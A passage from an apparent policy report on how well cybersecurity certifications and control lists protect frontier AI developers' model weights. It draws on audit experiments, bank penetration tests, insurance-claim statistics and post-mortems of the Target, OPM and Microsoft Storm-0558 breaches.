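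The researchers then checked 1,203 live websites that took card payments, using a tool that looked for 17 of the flaws without disturbing the sites. At least one flaw that should have cost a site its certificate appeared on 86% of them. The researchers assumed that every site had a certificate, because banks require one. The 86% figure makes the sites look worse than they were, because the most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of sites, can be exploited only with some further work. These sites failed to check that scripts loaded from elsewhere had not changed. About 14% of sites let customers send sensitive information without encryption, 5% exposed a database to the internet, and none used the default database password.

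This design exposes controls that are missing or weak despite certification. It does not test for coverage gaps, because the researchers planted only flaws that the card industry's rules already address. It also leaves out on-site audits, in which an assessor inspects the systems and interviews staff. The card industry requires these only of its largest merchants, and a frontier developer would presumably face a similar audit. Most smaller merchants rely on scans and a self-assessment questionnaire. A scanner can verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest version.

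Regulators could use the same method under any law that relies on auditors, as the one in Illinois does. They could build a replica of part of a developer's network, plant known faults in it, and see which auditors report them. The PCI council already tests scanning companies this way before approving them, and it told the researchers that it keeps changing the tests so that the companies cannot learn the answers. Four approved services still certified the faulty shop, so a test of auditors has to check whether they will fail a paying client as well as whether they can find faults.

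*Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis on Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, similarly concludes, using different methods, that neither the basic certificate nor the Plus version, which includes hands-on tests, can serve as independent assurance. It draws on a survey of large organisations, a review of every relevant question and test in the scheme, and an interview with a former assessor.

### Hacking contests

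Researchers could measure a control's strength by having the same people attack a system with and without it. A capture-the-flag contest is a fairly cheap way to do this. The organisers hide pieces of data, called flags, in a purpose-built system, and players prove they have broken in by retrieving them.

In *Control effectiveness*, Erola, Axon and colleagues at Oxford (2021) used a contest of this kind to study security controls. Their stated motive was that companies and insurers need to reason accurately about residual risk. Di Tizio, Massacci and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general method that would estimate the risk of a break-in from contests and practice networks rather than from historical records or counts of vulnerabilities.

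Without such data, people rely on expert opinion. The Oxford group also asked 30 security practitioners to rate the 20 controls on the CIS list. *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of them considered every control effective. When each could name up to three controls as the most effective, no control received more than seven votes. The controls they rated highly were, if anything, slightly less common in practice. A regulator cannot use expert opinion of this kind to decide which controls to make compulsory.

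It also cannot supply the numbers needed to estimate residual risk properly. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022), in *A system to calculate Cyber Value-at-Risk*, built a model that simulates a company's possible losses. One input is the chance that each control will fail, and they note that organisations do not systematically record data on this.

A contest can show that a control is weak, and players who change tactics reveal a little about how attackers adapt. A contest cannot expose controls that exist only on paper, because the organisers install the controls themselves. It can reveal a coverage gap only if the gap exists in the test system, which normally has no disgruntled employees or dishonest suppliers. The results also depend heavily on who plays. A control's survival against a handful of skilled people for an afternoon is very weak evidence that it would withstand a hundred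 of them working for a year.

### Attacks on working banks

Threat-led testing uses a firm's working systems rather than an artificial network. Specialists first work out who would plausibly attack the firm and how, then hired attackers imitate that adversary. The Bank of England and other British regulators have run such a programme, CBEST, since 2014 for banks, insurers and other institutions whose failure could damage the financial system. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework applies the same idea in the European Union.

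Such a test comes closer than any other design to measuring *s*(*v*), the residual risk formula's term for the chance that an attack succeeds. A control that exists only on paper will not stop the testers, and a weak one may not. The testers can also use routes that no standard mentions. The test does not measure how often real attackers will try.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as obtaining a password or moving to another computer, not a complete break-in. The report doesn't count failed tactics, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Its descriptions of weaknesses are more useful than the total. Testers found unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little or nothing to verify a caller's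 identity. Most of these are failures of controls that appear on almost every control list.

The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) reports much the same weaknesses, and adds that some firms detected the testers but could not contain them. In both years, some firms failed to notice data leaving their networks. This failure would be especially serious at an AI developer, since noticing the transfer may be the last chance to stop a theft of weights.

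Such basic methods still work on these institutions, even though they are large and closely supervised. But the reports do not compare firms that follow control lists with firms that follow risk-based frameworks, so they cannot show which kind of standard leaves less risk. Most of the simulated attackers also wanted to disrupt the firm or make money, which is a different task from quietly copying one enormous file.

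If testers break in, they have proved that a way in exists, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the defences are secure, because testers with an even chance of getting in would still fail half the time. Even ten failures in a row would not be conclusive, because testers with a 26% chance on each attempt would produce that result about once in 20. A company is unlikely to pay for ten full tests of the same defences, and the defences would have changed by the tenth. Test results also apply only to attackers whose skills, money and scruples are similar to the testers'. A firm can give testers an employee's account to see what a disloyal employee could do, but that does not show how easily someone could recruit one.

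### What a short test cannot imitate

CBEST's simulated adversaries include highly capable state actors, and its testers can change their methods as they go. But imitating a state's known techniques doesn't give testers the people and time that RAND assumes attackers have at the top of its scale. None of the studies here simulated a state attacker with years to carry out an attack.

Time helps an attacker even if their skills stay the same. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each week of being exposed to a usable flaw that has no patch. Testers who work for six weeks have about an 11% chance of coming across one, while a spy agency that watches the same network for three years has a 96% chance. The agency can also place a recruit in the company or tamper with equipment before delivery, which may take longer than any test lasts. Threat-led tests can therefore show how attackers adapt during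 an engagement, but not over years.

State attackers do not always need to be patient. According to the NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, the five Cyber Essentials controls came out of an investigation into attacks on several large organisations. The investigators judged that each attack came from a capable attacker using techniques that were not cutting-edge, and that at least one of the five controls would have stopped it from progressing. This is a good reason to make basic controls compulsory for frontier developers too, but it does not show what the same attackers would have done next if the controls had stopped them.

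## Statistics from breaches and insurance claims

Researchers can use insurance claims and breach records to test whether firms with a given control or certificate suffer fewer incidents than firms without it. These records cover thousands of firms over several years, and real criminals choose the targets. Hired testers, by contrast, can spend only a few weeks on a few firms.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collected 18 studies of this kind, 11 from industry and seven from academia. Each study had to use data from real systems that faced real attackers, and to measure an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. The studies yielded 128 statistical results, which measured such different things that an average would have meant little. Woods and Seymour instead looked for controls that ranked near the top in study after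 study.

Woods and Seymour both list Coalition, a cyber insurer, as an affiliation, and Coalition's own claims report is one of the 18 studies. The article declares no conflict of interest. However, the main findings do not obviously serve an insurer, since they favour routine maintenance over anything a company could sell.

### What predicts a claim

An organisation's attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach and try to break into, was the strongest predictor of incidents. A firm can shrink it through hardening, which means closing unused network ports and switching off features nobody needs. The insurance broker Marsh found the largest effect when it compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Woods and Seymour report Marsh's results as the chance of a claim among firms that said they lacked a control, divided by the chance among firms that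 said they had it.

| Control | Ratio | Reduction in the chance of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 82% |
| Special protection for administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of individual computers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

Marsh analyzed each control separately. A firm that hardens its systems probably does many other sensible things, and the estimated effect of hardening includes the effects of those too. The order of the controls is therefore more believable than the sizes of the effects.

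How quickly firms install security patches ranked second overall. In each of two studies that scanned firms' systems from outside, it was the second-best predictor of claims, after a score that combined several indicators. Coalition found that customers with even one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim. Customers using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim, the highest ratio in the study.

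Much of a firm's attack surface comes from its size, which no security control can change. One academic study in the review counted abuses of web hosting companies' networks, such as fake bank pages. The number of addresses and domains each company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, while dozens of security measurements explained only another 3%. The broker Gallagher Re likewise found that revenue was the most important predictor of claims.

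The insurer At-Bay found that 0.19% of its customers with Microsoft's on-premises email server made a claim, compared with 0.07% of those with Google's cloud email. Coalition found that firms with exposed devices from one supplier of remote access equipment were three times as likely to make a claim. Woods and Seymour do not think a government should endorse or blacklist products on such evidence, because the firms that chose each product may differ in other ways. For example, a firm that still runs its own email server may be older and have more neglected machines.

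### Where the results disagree

Academic researchers mostly count low-level events such as infected devices, while insurers count claims. If a security team cleans an infected laptop within the hour, the infection appears in an academic's data but not in an insurer's. The two kinds of study are therefore hard to compare, and some of their apparent disagreements may come from this difference. Commercial interest may explain others. For example, BitSight, which sells security ratings, found that its own summary score was the best predictor of ransomware.

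*Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, reports less encouraging results for controls than the insurers do. None of the many security measures in its model, including anti-malware software, email security and access controls, significantly predicted incidents on its own. Large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely than small ones to have had an incident. The controls may still help. Firms tend to adopt them together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and a yes-or-no question about anti-malware software gives little information about how well a firm runs it.

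Findings differ most on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by 99%. In Marsh's data, it had the weakest effect of the 11 controls tested. Woods and Seymour suggest that this may be because companies roll it out unevenly, or because Marsh's clients face attackers skilled enough to get around it.

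Either may be true, but the two figures could also be consistent. An extra login check prevents only claims that begin with a stolen login. If such claims made up 31% of the total, a control that stopped 99% of them would reduce all claims by about 31%, which is what Marsh found. For a regulator, then, a control's success against the type of attack it targets is a poor guide to how much it reduces a company's total risk.

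Short lists based on the evidence also differ. *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from Indiana University's research centre CACR, describes a search for systematic studies with a documented method. Only three qualified, and CACR used them to select 12 safeguards from the CIS Controls. Three of the 12 require multi-factor authentication in different places, but none requires prompt patching of ordinary software, which came second in Woods and Seymour's ranking. One of the three sources was CIS's own Community Defense Model, which does not measure whether firms suffered fewer attacks.

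### What the ranking implies for a mandate

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control, and that mandating specific controls is therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first claim fits their evidence well. For instance, patching speed measures how diligently administrators work, and every firm in the data presumably installs some patches.

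The second claim is weaker. None of the results they describe compares firms that had to adopt a control with firms that were free to choose, so the studies do not test mandates. One study offers some support for a list. Gandal and colleagues surveyed Israeli firms about six easy controls that would make an ordinary control list, including prompt updates, a strong password policy and two-factor authentication. Of the firms that had all six, 42% reported an attack in the past year, compared with 80% of the others. The firms themselves reported both their controls and their attacks.

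A list can also specify how well a control must work, for example by requiring firms to install patches within a set number of days. Woods and Seymour object that this wastes effort, because attackers never exploit about 95% of known flaws. They prefer public information that helps firms choose which flaws to patch, such as the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. But a mandate could set a short deadline only for the flaws in that catalogue. A frontier developer also has less reason than a small business to ignore the other 95%, since a well-funded attacker can learn to exploit a flaw that criminals have not used.

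Many insurers require security controls as a condition of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums that they pay out in claims. Over eight years, the best quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios 29% lower than the market's on average. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware surged. The paper argues that accurate pricing cannot fully explain these differences, and attributes them partly to mandated controls and careful selection of customers. An insurer can improve its loss ratio by turning away badly run firms, without making anyone safer, but a regulator cannot do the same because it has to deal with every developer.

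### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

According to the best-known statistic about a certificate, organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, the British list of five controls, were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. A minister cited the figure in the UK government's 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* and said the government could now "prove" the scheme worked. The figure also appears in *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* by IASME, the company that runs the scheme. The government was still using it in September 2026, according to *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026).

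The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by Britain's technology department (DSIT) and published by the government on the day of the speech, cites a smaller figure of 80% fewer claims, based on data for 2022. This figure compares certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy, which is better than comparing them with firms in general. However, a percentage like this is hard to judge without the number of claims. If uncertified firms had made 12 claims and an equal number of certified firms had made one, the difference would be 92%, but two more claims from the certified firms would have reduced it to 75%.

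The policy may cause some of the gap. British organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get cyber insurance with their certificate if they certify the whole organisation (Hinton, 2026, *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*). A firm that receives cover as an extra may forget that it has it, while a firm that bought the same policy may have been worried about an attack and will remember to claim.

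The evaluation also surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. DSIT suggests that they may already have been more security-minded, and that overconfidence may also have affected their answers. Holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among the others, and 76% had taken precautions beyond the five controls. Their greater concern and extra precautions could reduce claims even if the certificate had no effect.

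Organisations that were required to get certified would provide better evidence for a mandate. St James's Place, a British wealth management company, makes every business in its partnership network obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, the version with hands-on tests. IASME quotes the company as reporting "around 80% reduction" in security incidents, which the company attributes directly to the scheme. Self-selection within the network can't explain this, because careless partners had to take part too. But the figure is the company's own before-and-after comparison, and incidents might have fallen for other reasons in the same period.

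The mix of certified firms is about to change. Certificates reached a record 61,430 in the year to June 2026, but nearly three-quarters of the basic ones were renewals, and Muncaster points out that Britain has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses. In November 2026, the government began offering these businesses a 75% discount and gave some suppliers of large companies free certification, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). If this attracts less careful firms, the gap in claims may narrow even if the controls work as well as before. If too many firms applied for free certification, the government could allocate it by lottery and compare winners' later claims with losers', which would provide much stronger evidence than the 92% figure.

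### ISO 27001 holders without the basics

The British evaluation also allows an unusual comparison between a risk-based certificate, ISO 27001, and a control list, Cyber Essentials. Of the 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 29% and 55%. DSIT takes this as a sign that Cyber Essentials could protect organisations that already follow other standards.

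This seems right, though some of the 53 may have had good reasons for leaving out a control, as ISO 27001 allows. The figure shows that a risk-based certificate does not guarantee basic controls, but it does not measure whether those organisations suffered more breaches than organisations with all five controls.

Company performance is a poor substitute for breach data because a certificate can raise sales without stopping an attack. In the same evaluation, Cyber Essentials holders said that a third of the contracts they had signed in the previous year required the certificate, and 69% thought it had made them more competitive. An ISO 27001 certificate can also bring in customers, so a study that found higher profits among certified firms would mostly be measuring the certificate's commercial value.

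### How statistics can mislead

An invented example shows how large the effect of self-selection can be. Suppose a certificate has no effect on claims, and each year careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim and careless firms have a 5% chance. If 1,000 certified firms include 900 careful and 100 careless ones, they should make 9 + 5 = 14 claims. If 1,000 uncertified firms include 200 careful and 800 careless ones, they should make 2 + 40 = 42. The certified firms make 67% fewer claims, entirely because careful firms are more likely to apply.

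Self-selection can only explain a gap up to a certain size. If the certificate has no effect, the gap between the groups can't be wider than the gap between careful and careless firms, which is 80% in this example. To produce a gap of 92%, careless firms would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones. That is a big difference between firms that buy the same small-business policy, so the five controls probably account for part of the real gap, though how much is unknown.

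Questionnaires cause a different error because they also count controls that do not work. Suppose a control reduces the chance of a claim from 10% to 1%, but only half of the firms that report having it have installed it properly. Firms that report the control would then have an average 5.5% chance of a claim, so a researcher would find that it cuts claims by 45%, although a working version cuts them by 90%. The 45% figure is the right forecast for a law that only requires companies to report whether they have the control, while 90% is closer if the law requires the control to be tested.

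Undetected thefts can make an effective control look harmful. Suppose 1,000 firms with good monitoring suffer 20 data thefts in a year, and 1,000 firms without it suffer 40. The first group detects 80% of its thefts and the second detects 20%. The firms with monitoring would then record 16 thefts and the others 8, so monitoring would appear to have doubled the number of thefts when it had halved it.

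Rice Business, a publication of Rice University's business school, describes a study by Borle in which higher spending on IT security was associated with a higher risk of data theft, in both government and industry. One explanation the article offers is that organisations buy too much software and neglect administrative and physical controls. Another possibility is that organisations with valuable data both spend more and attract more thieves.

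Woods and Böhme explain such results with a causal model in *SoK*, their 2021 review of research on cyber risk. The harm an organisation suffers depends on its security, the threat (who is attacking, and how hard) and its exposure (how much there is to attack). Threat and exposure also influence how much security the organisation buys. A researcher who compares only security and harm can therefore find that organisations that spend more on security, or install more updates, have more break-ins. Studies that account for threat and exposure find that security matters, especially if they measure it with several indicators instead of one.

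Newer data fit this model. *Cyber Risk Structure*, the security company Trend Micro's analysis of its customers in 2025, found that damage was most closely related to how intensely a customer was attacked. Weaknesses in the customer's own systems mattered more when the attacks were heavy. A badly protected firm may suffer little damage under light attack, so a sample full of such firms will understate how much controls help a heavily attacked firm.

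Security incidents can also lead organisations to improve their controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same medium and large businesses and high-income charities more than once. Organisations that had suffered a damaging incident by the first interview were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by the next one. Minor incidents had no clear effect. A one-off survey of past incidents and present controls would therefore find some recent victims among the best-protected organisations.

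In their 2021 review, Woods and Böhme thought the evidence could not yet show which security measures reduce harm. Three years later, Woods and Seymour were willing to rank controls, mainly because insurers had begun publishing claims data. The newer studies have more data on outcomes but do little to correct for bias. Most still compare firms that have a control with firms that do not, and none is a randomised trial. Woods and Böhme also warned that researchers tend to study whatever they can scan from the internet, so internal controls, which a developer would depend on to protect weights, get much less attention.

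### Real and nominal adoption

American hospitals must report many of their breaches, so researchers can study how having a security control differs from using it. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst et al., 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded breaches. It used characteristics such as size, age and ownership to separate hospitals that probably adopted technology for show from those that built it into their work. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It helped more at the hospitals that built it into their work, and the benefit took time to appear.

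Angst and colleagues inferred which hospitals were adopting security products for show, without inspecting them. A small, old hospital might have more breaches simply because it had less money. Still, their result agrees with Woods and Seymour's, from quite different data, and suggests that a regulator who counts a company's security products will learn little about its security.

In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson compared healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach with those that invested after one. Those that invested early had fewer later failures, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had prompted the investment. This makes the statistics weaker support for a mandate, because most firms in the claims data chose their own controls, and the same controls may achieve less at a firm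 that installs them only because it must.

David Thaw's *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* comes closest to comparing the two kinds of standard. It compares American management-based rules for health and financial companies with state laws on reporting breaches. The state laws are partly prescriptive in effect, because companies usually don't have to report losing encrypted data and so have a strong reason to encrypt it. Thaw concluded that the two approaches together worked better than either alone. The size of the benefit is uncertain because his data consist of reported breaches, and reporting laws change how many breaches become known. The study is a reasonable argument for combining the approaches, but its prescriptive rule amounts to little more than one control, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a list of a hundred controls.

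### Ordinary crime

The statistics support a fairly short list of measures against ordinary cybercrime. In several independent datasets, firms that close unnecessary network openings, patch quickly and stop using unsupported software suffer fewer incidents, and there are good technical reasons to expect this. Firms with Cyber Essentials certification make fewer insurance claims, and the difference is probably too large for self-selection to explain entirely. The statistics don't show how much a compulsory list would reduce crime against firms that would rather not follow it.

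Breach and insurance claims statistics also provide little evidence of whether security is improving overall. *Counting the costs*, from the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes the lack of reliable outcome measures as a critical blind spot in US policy. Britain's NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in its 2026 review, down from 204 a year earlier. Hinton notes that the review does not explain the fall and warns against reading incident reports as a simple trend.

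Some of the evidence on criminal attacks also applies to state espionage. According to the NCSC, 88% of incidents at large British organisations began through internet-facing applications, phishing, misused accounts or remote access services. It also found that recent state-backed attacks relied mostly on known vulnerabilities. A frontier developer that neglected patching would therefore make attacks easier for foreign agencies as well as for criminals.

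### Why theft by a state hardly shows

The NCSC's figures cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. The scheme was designed to stop a much less capable attacker. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* gives its threat model as an attack from the internet with publicly known tools. The 92% figure, which may not be exact, comes from small organisations that face that sort of attacker.

A control can be much less effective against an attacker who targets a particular victim. In a study of Google accounts that Woods and Seymour describe, login checks that relied on the user's own device prevented 94% of phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted attacks. Targeted attacks therefore succeeded about four times as often, 24% of the time compared with 6%. The banks and retailers in an insurer's data mostly face untargeted attacks, but a developer that holds model weights has to expect targeted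 ones. The study also did not measure how often the most capable agencies would succeed.

Insurance claims are also a poor measure of the harm from model theft. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a study of large incidents that hit many insured firms at once, notes that claims data contain insured losses rather than full economic losses, and that the figures for open claims are estimates or placeholders. The theft of a model might harm people all over the world but cause its developer little insured loss, and a theft that went undetected would produce no claim.

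Even if every theft came to light, the small number of developers would also make it hard to tell whether a control list works. Suppose a list cut a company's yearly chance of a theft from 2% to 1%. By a standard formula, a researcher would need about 2,300 company-years of data with the list, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Five developers would need more than 900 years to produce that much data. Researchers could add other companies that states try to steal from, such as chip designers and defence contractors, but only if those companies disclosed their thefts and had defences similar enough for a valid comparison.

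## Case histories: certified organisations that were breached and regulators that changed their rules

Five developers cannot produce 900 years of data, so rule-writers will also have to learn from individual security failures at other organisations. A good official inquiry reconstructs how the attackers got past each control, which insurance claims rarely record. American investigators have reconstructed breaches in this way at a retailer, a government agency and a cloud provider.

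### Target, 2013

In September 2013, an outside assessor found that the retailer Target complied with PCI DSS, the payment card industry's control list. On 12 November, attackers entered its network. By mid-December, they had copied about 40 million card numbers and the contact details of up to 70 million customers. Senate Commerce Committee staff reconstructed the attack in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target had not finished its forensic examination, so the staff relied on press reports and published expert analyses, and several steps remain unconfirmed.

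The attackers began with a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that could log in to Target's network to send bills and manage projects. They apparently stole its password with an infected email. The contractor reportedly used a free anti-malware program that did not check files as they arrived. From the contractor's account, the attackers somehow reached the tills, where they installed software that read card details from memory before the tills sent them on. A basic version of this software sold for around $2,000 on criminal forums.

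Target's intrusion detection system reportedly raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed the software that would send the data out, and again when they updated it. The company's antivirus software flagged the same server. Target's security staff did not act on the alerts and had not allowed the detection system to delete such software automatically. Over the next two weeks, the attackers moved 11 gigabytes of data to a server in Russia. Target learned of the theft from the Department of Justice. The company later put its costs at $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

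Weak controls explain most of what went wrong at Target. Nobody responded to its alarms, and whatever separation existed between the contractors' systems and the tills did not stop the attackers. PCI DSS also had a coverage gap. It required two-factor authentication for remote logins to the payment network, but the contractors' billing system did not count as part of that network, and Target rarely required two-factor authentication from small contractors. Target could have complied fully with the standard without changing how contractors logged in to the billing system.

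The attackers may also have used a default account that came with management software. PCI DSS requires companies to remove or change such accounts, so if this theory is right, the company had not applied a required control even though it had passed its assessment two months earlier. The attackers appear to have adapted their method to encryption, which protects card numbers in storage and in transit. A till has to hold the numbers unencrypted for a moment, and the attackers took them then. AI chips similarly need weights in usable form while they run a model.

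### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014 and 2015

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept background investigation files on people who applied for security clearances. Attackers whom many link to the Chinese government stole the files of 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them. Some files described debts, drug use or mental illness. As with stolen model weights, nobody could undo the loss. Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, cites a Washington Post report that the CIA withdrew officers from its embassy in Beijing, mainly because the stolen files could help China identify them.

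Federal agencies must follow NIST's authorisation cycle, in which assessors examine each system and a senior official decides whether it may run. Esser (2015), who ran the audits for the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told Congress how OPM had applied the cycle. In fiscal 2014, 21 systems were due for authorisation, and OPM failed to complete 11 of them on time. Two of the 11 supported more than 65% of the systems OPM ran itself, and two more belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. The auditors recommended that the director consider shutting down the systems that lacked authorisation, but OPM did not shut any down.

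OPM's record on login checks was similar. The White House budget office had told agencies to require identity cards for access to all their systems by the start of fiscal 2012. Three years later, more than 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to enter the network, but none of its 47 major applications did. Counting only workstations would have shown near-perfect compliance. OPM also owned tools for finding weaknesses in its servers, but some lacked the passwords they needed to work, and OPM had no accurate list of the servers.

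The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the product of a year-long investigation, found that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated recommendations from the inspector general. The committee's timeline, as Krebs on Security relates it, shows how hard it can be to remove a capable attacker. OPM learned of one intruder in March 2014 and watched him for two months to learn his methods. In May, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials. OPM expelled the first later that month and thought it had solved the problem, but the second stayed, took the background files that summer, and went undetected until April 2015.

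OPM failed mostly because its controls existed only on paper. It had not complied, so the breach is poor evidence about the risk that remains after compliance but much better evidence about mandates. OPM had a detailed catalogue of controls and annual audits that correctly identified the problems, but Esser thought the delays continued because the managers who owned the systems faced no consequences for missing an authorisation.

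In April 2015, OPM's chief information officer signed a memo that extended the 11 expired authorisations. McFarland (2015), the agency's inspector general, pointed out in *Statement of the Honorable Patrick E. McFarland* that the budget office does not accept extensions and that nobody had yet done the assessments. He also rejected the excuse that the agency's computers were too old to protect, since some of the breached systems could have used modern encryption. The next year's audit, the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit*, found up to 23 major systems without valid authorisation. In 2016, the agency rushed through the backlog, and auditors criticised the quality of that work too, according to Nextgov's *2 Years After Massive Breach, OPM Isn’t Sufficiently Vetting IT Systems* (2017). The auditors added that a system without authorisation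 is not necessarily insecure but is more likely to contain undiscovered weaknesses.

### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023, a group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. It opened the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, made up of government officials and private-sector security specialists, interviewed Microsoft, its competitors and several victims.

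When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the company's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail servers check the signature before letting the user in, so anyone who has the key can sign their own tokens. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. Because of a flaw in how the mail servers checked tokens, the key also worked for business and government accounts. The key and the flaw together let the group read almost any mailbox on the service, anywhere in the world.

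Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys manually and infrequently. In 2021, the manual process contributed to a large outage, and the company stopped replacing the keys. It had automated the process for its business customers but not yet for consumers, and it had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.

Nobody outside the group knows how it got the key. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a secret quantum computer, and had confirmed none of them by the time the board finished its work. Microsoft lacked the logs that might have settled the question. In September 2023, it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when it fails. It soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it took six months to correct the statement.

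The board found that existing government requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, takes many of its controls from SP 800-53. That catalogue has a control for managing keys, but each organisation defines its own requirements for storing and destroying them, so a company could set weak requirements and still comply.

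The flaw in the token check was a weak control, and the decision to stop replacing keys was in effect a risk acceptance, whether or not anyone at Microsoft recorded it as one. The company weighed a recent outage against a possible future theft. Langner and Pederson expected businesses to reason this way about power stations.

Microsoft cancelled the key in late June and almost immediately saw the group try to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing. The group had long shown interest in this kind of secret. Google linked at least one entity associated with the group to the 2009 attacks on Google and other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, a maker of login devices.

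Other cloud providers had responded to the 2009 attacks by redesigning their identity systems. Google, for example, began recording the tokens it issued in a database wherever possible, so that it could recognise forgeries. The board describes these changes as responses to a recognised threat, not to a regulation. Freedom to choose controls therefore led to strong protection at several companies but weak protection at one that held the email of much of the federal government.

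### How far a signing key resembles model weights

The signing key, like a set of weights, was a file that a thief could copy without removing the original, and it gave access to far more than the file itself. A state-linked group kept trying for years to get it. But the key differed from weights in three ways that matter for a developer.

Microsoft could cancel the key, and any later attempt to use it exposed the attackers, but a developer cannot cancel stolen weights. Using the key also left traces in Microsoft's systems. The State Department noticed them because it had paid extra for detailed logs, which few if any of the other victims had bought, and had written its own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. A thief can run a stolen model on a private computer, where the developer has no logs.

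The last difference, size, favours the developer. Copying several terabytes of weights takes time and may attract attention, whereas a key is small enough to pass through any practical bandwidth limit in an instant. The closest match to Microsoft's key inside an AI company is therefore the key that decrypts the weights. A thief would also need the encrypted files, but could copy them first and wait years for the key, so developers need to protect old keys for as long as anyone might hold a copy of the files they unlock.

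The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that providers keep records of access to such keys for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. It suggested ten years or more for some valuable logs. The American power standard requires only 90 days.

### Why famous failures cannot give a rate

One breach at a certified retailer does not show that certification fails, though critics of control lists often cite Target as proof that it does. Suppose that 10,000 retailers are certified, and that certification cuts each one's yearly chance of a serious breach from 1% to 0.1%. About ten of them would still suffer a serious breach each year, compared with about 100 if certification had no effect. A reader who knows of only one breached retailer cannot tell which is the case, because the breaches that certification prevents are not reported.

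The opposite argument, that no truly compliant firm suffers a breach, is just as weak. Stevens and colleagues divided a later version of PCI DSS into 851 controls. If a firm had a 99.5% chance of meeting each control on a given day, independently of the others, it would meet all of them on only 1.4% of days. Investigators will therefore nearly always find a missed requirement after a breach, whether or not it contributed to the breach.

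Hindsight also biases inquiries. Investigators trace the attackers' path and find the missed chances to stop them, but they do not examine similar firms where staff ignored the same kind of alert and nothing happened. The alert at Target had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate Commerce Committee staff accept that the security team may have mistaken it for another false alarm.

The Microsoft inquiry comes closest to solving this problem because the board compared Microsoft with its competitors. But the board interviewed those competitors rather than investigating them, so a provider that had lost a key without noticing would have looked just as good.

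All three organisations first learned from an outsider that they had been breached, although Target's own software had already raised alarms. The Department of Justice told Target, the government's computer emergency team told OPM, and a customer told Microsoft. Breaches that nobody noticed cannot appear in a collection like this one. Case histories can show that a kind of failure happens, but measuring how often it happens requires statistics. The Target case shows that a certified company can ignore its own alarms, and the Microsoft case shows that a gap in government requirements can matter a great deal.

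### Pipelines: from a list to a plan

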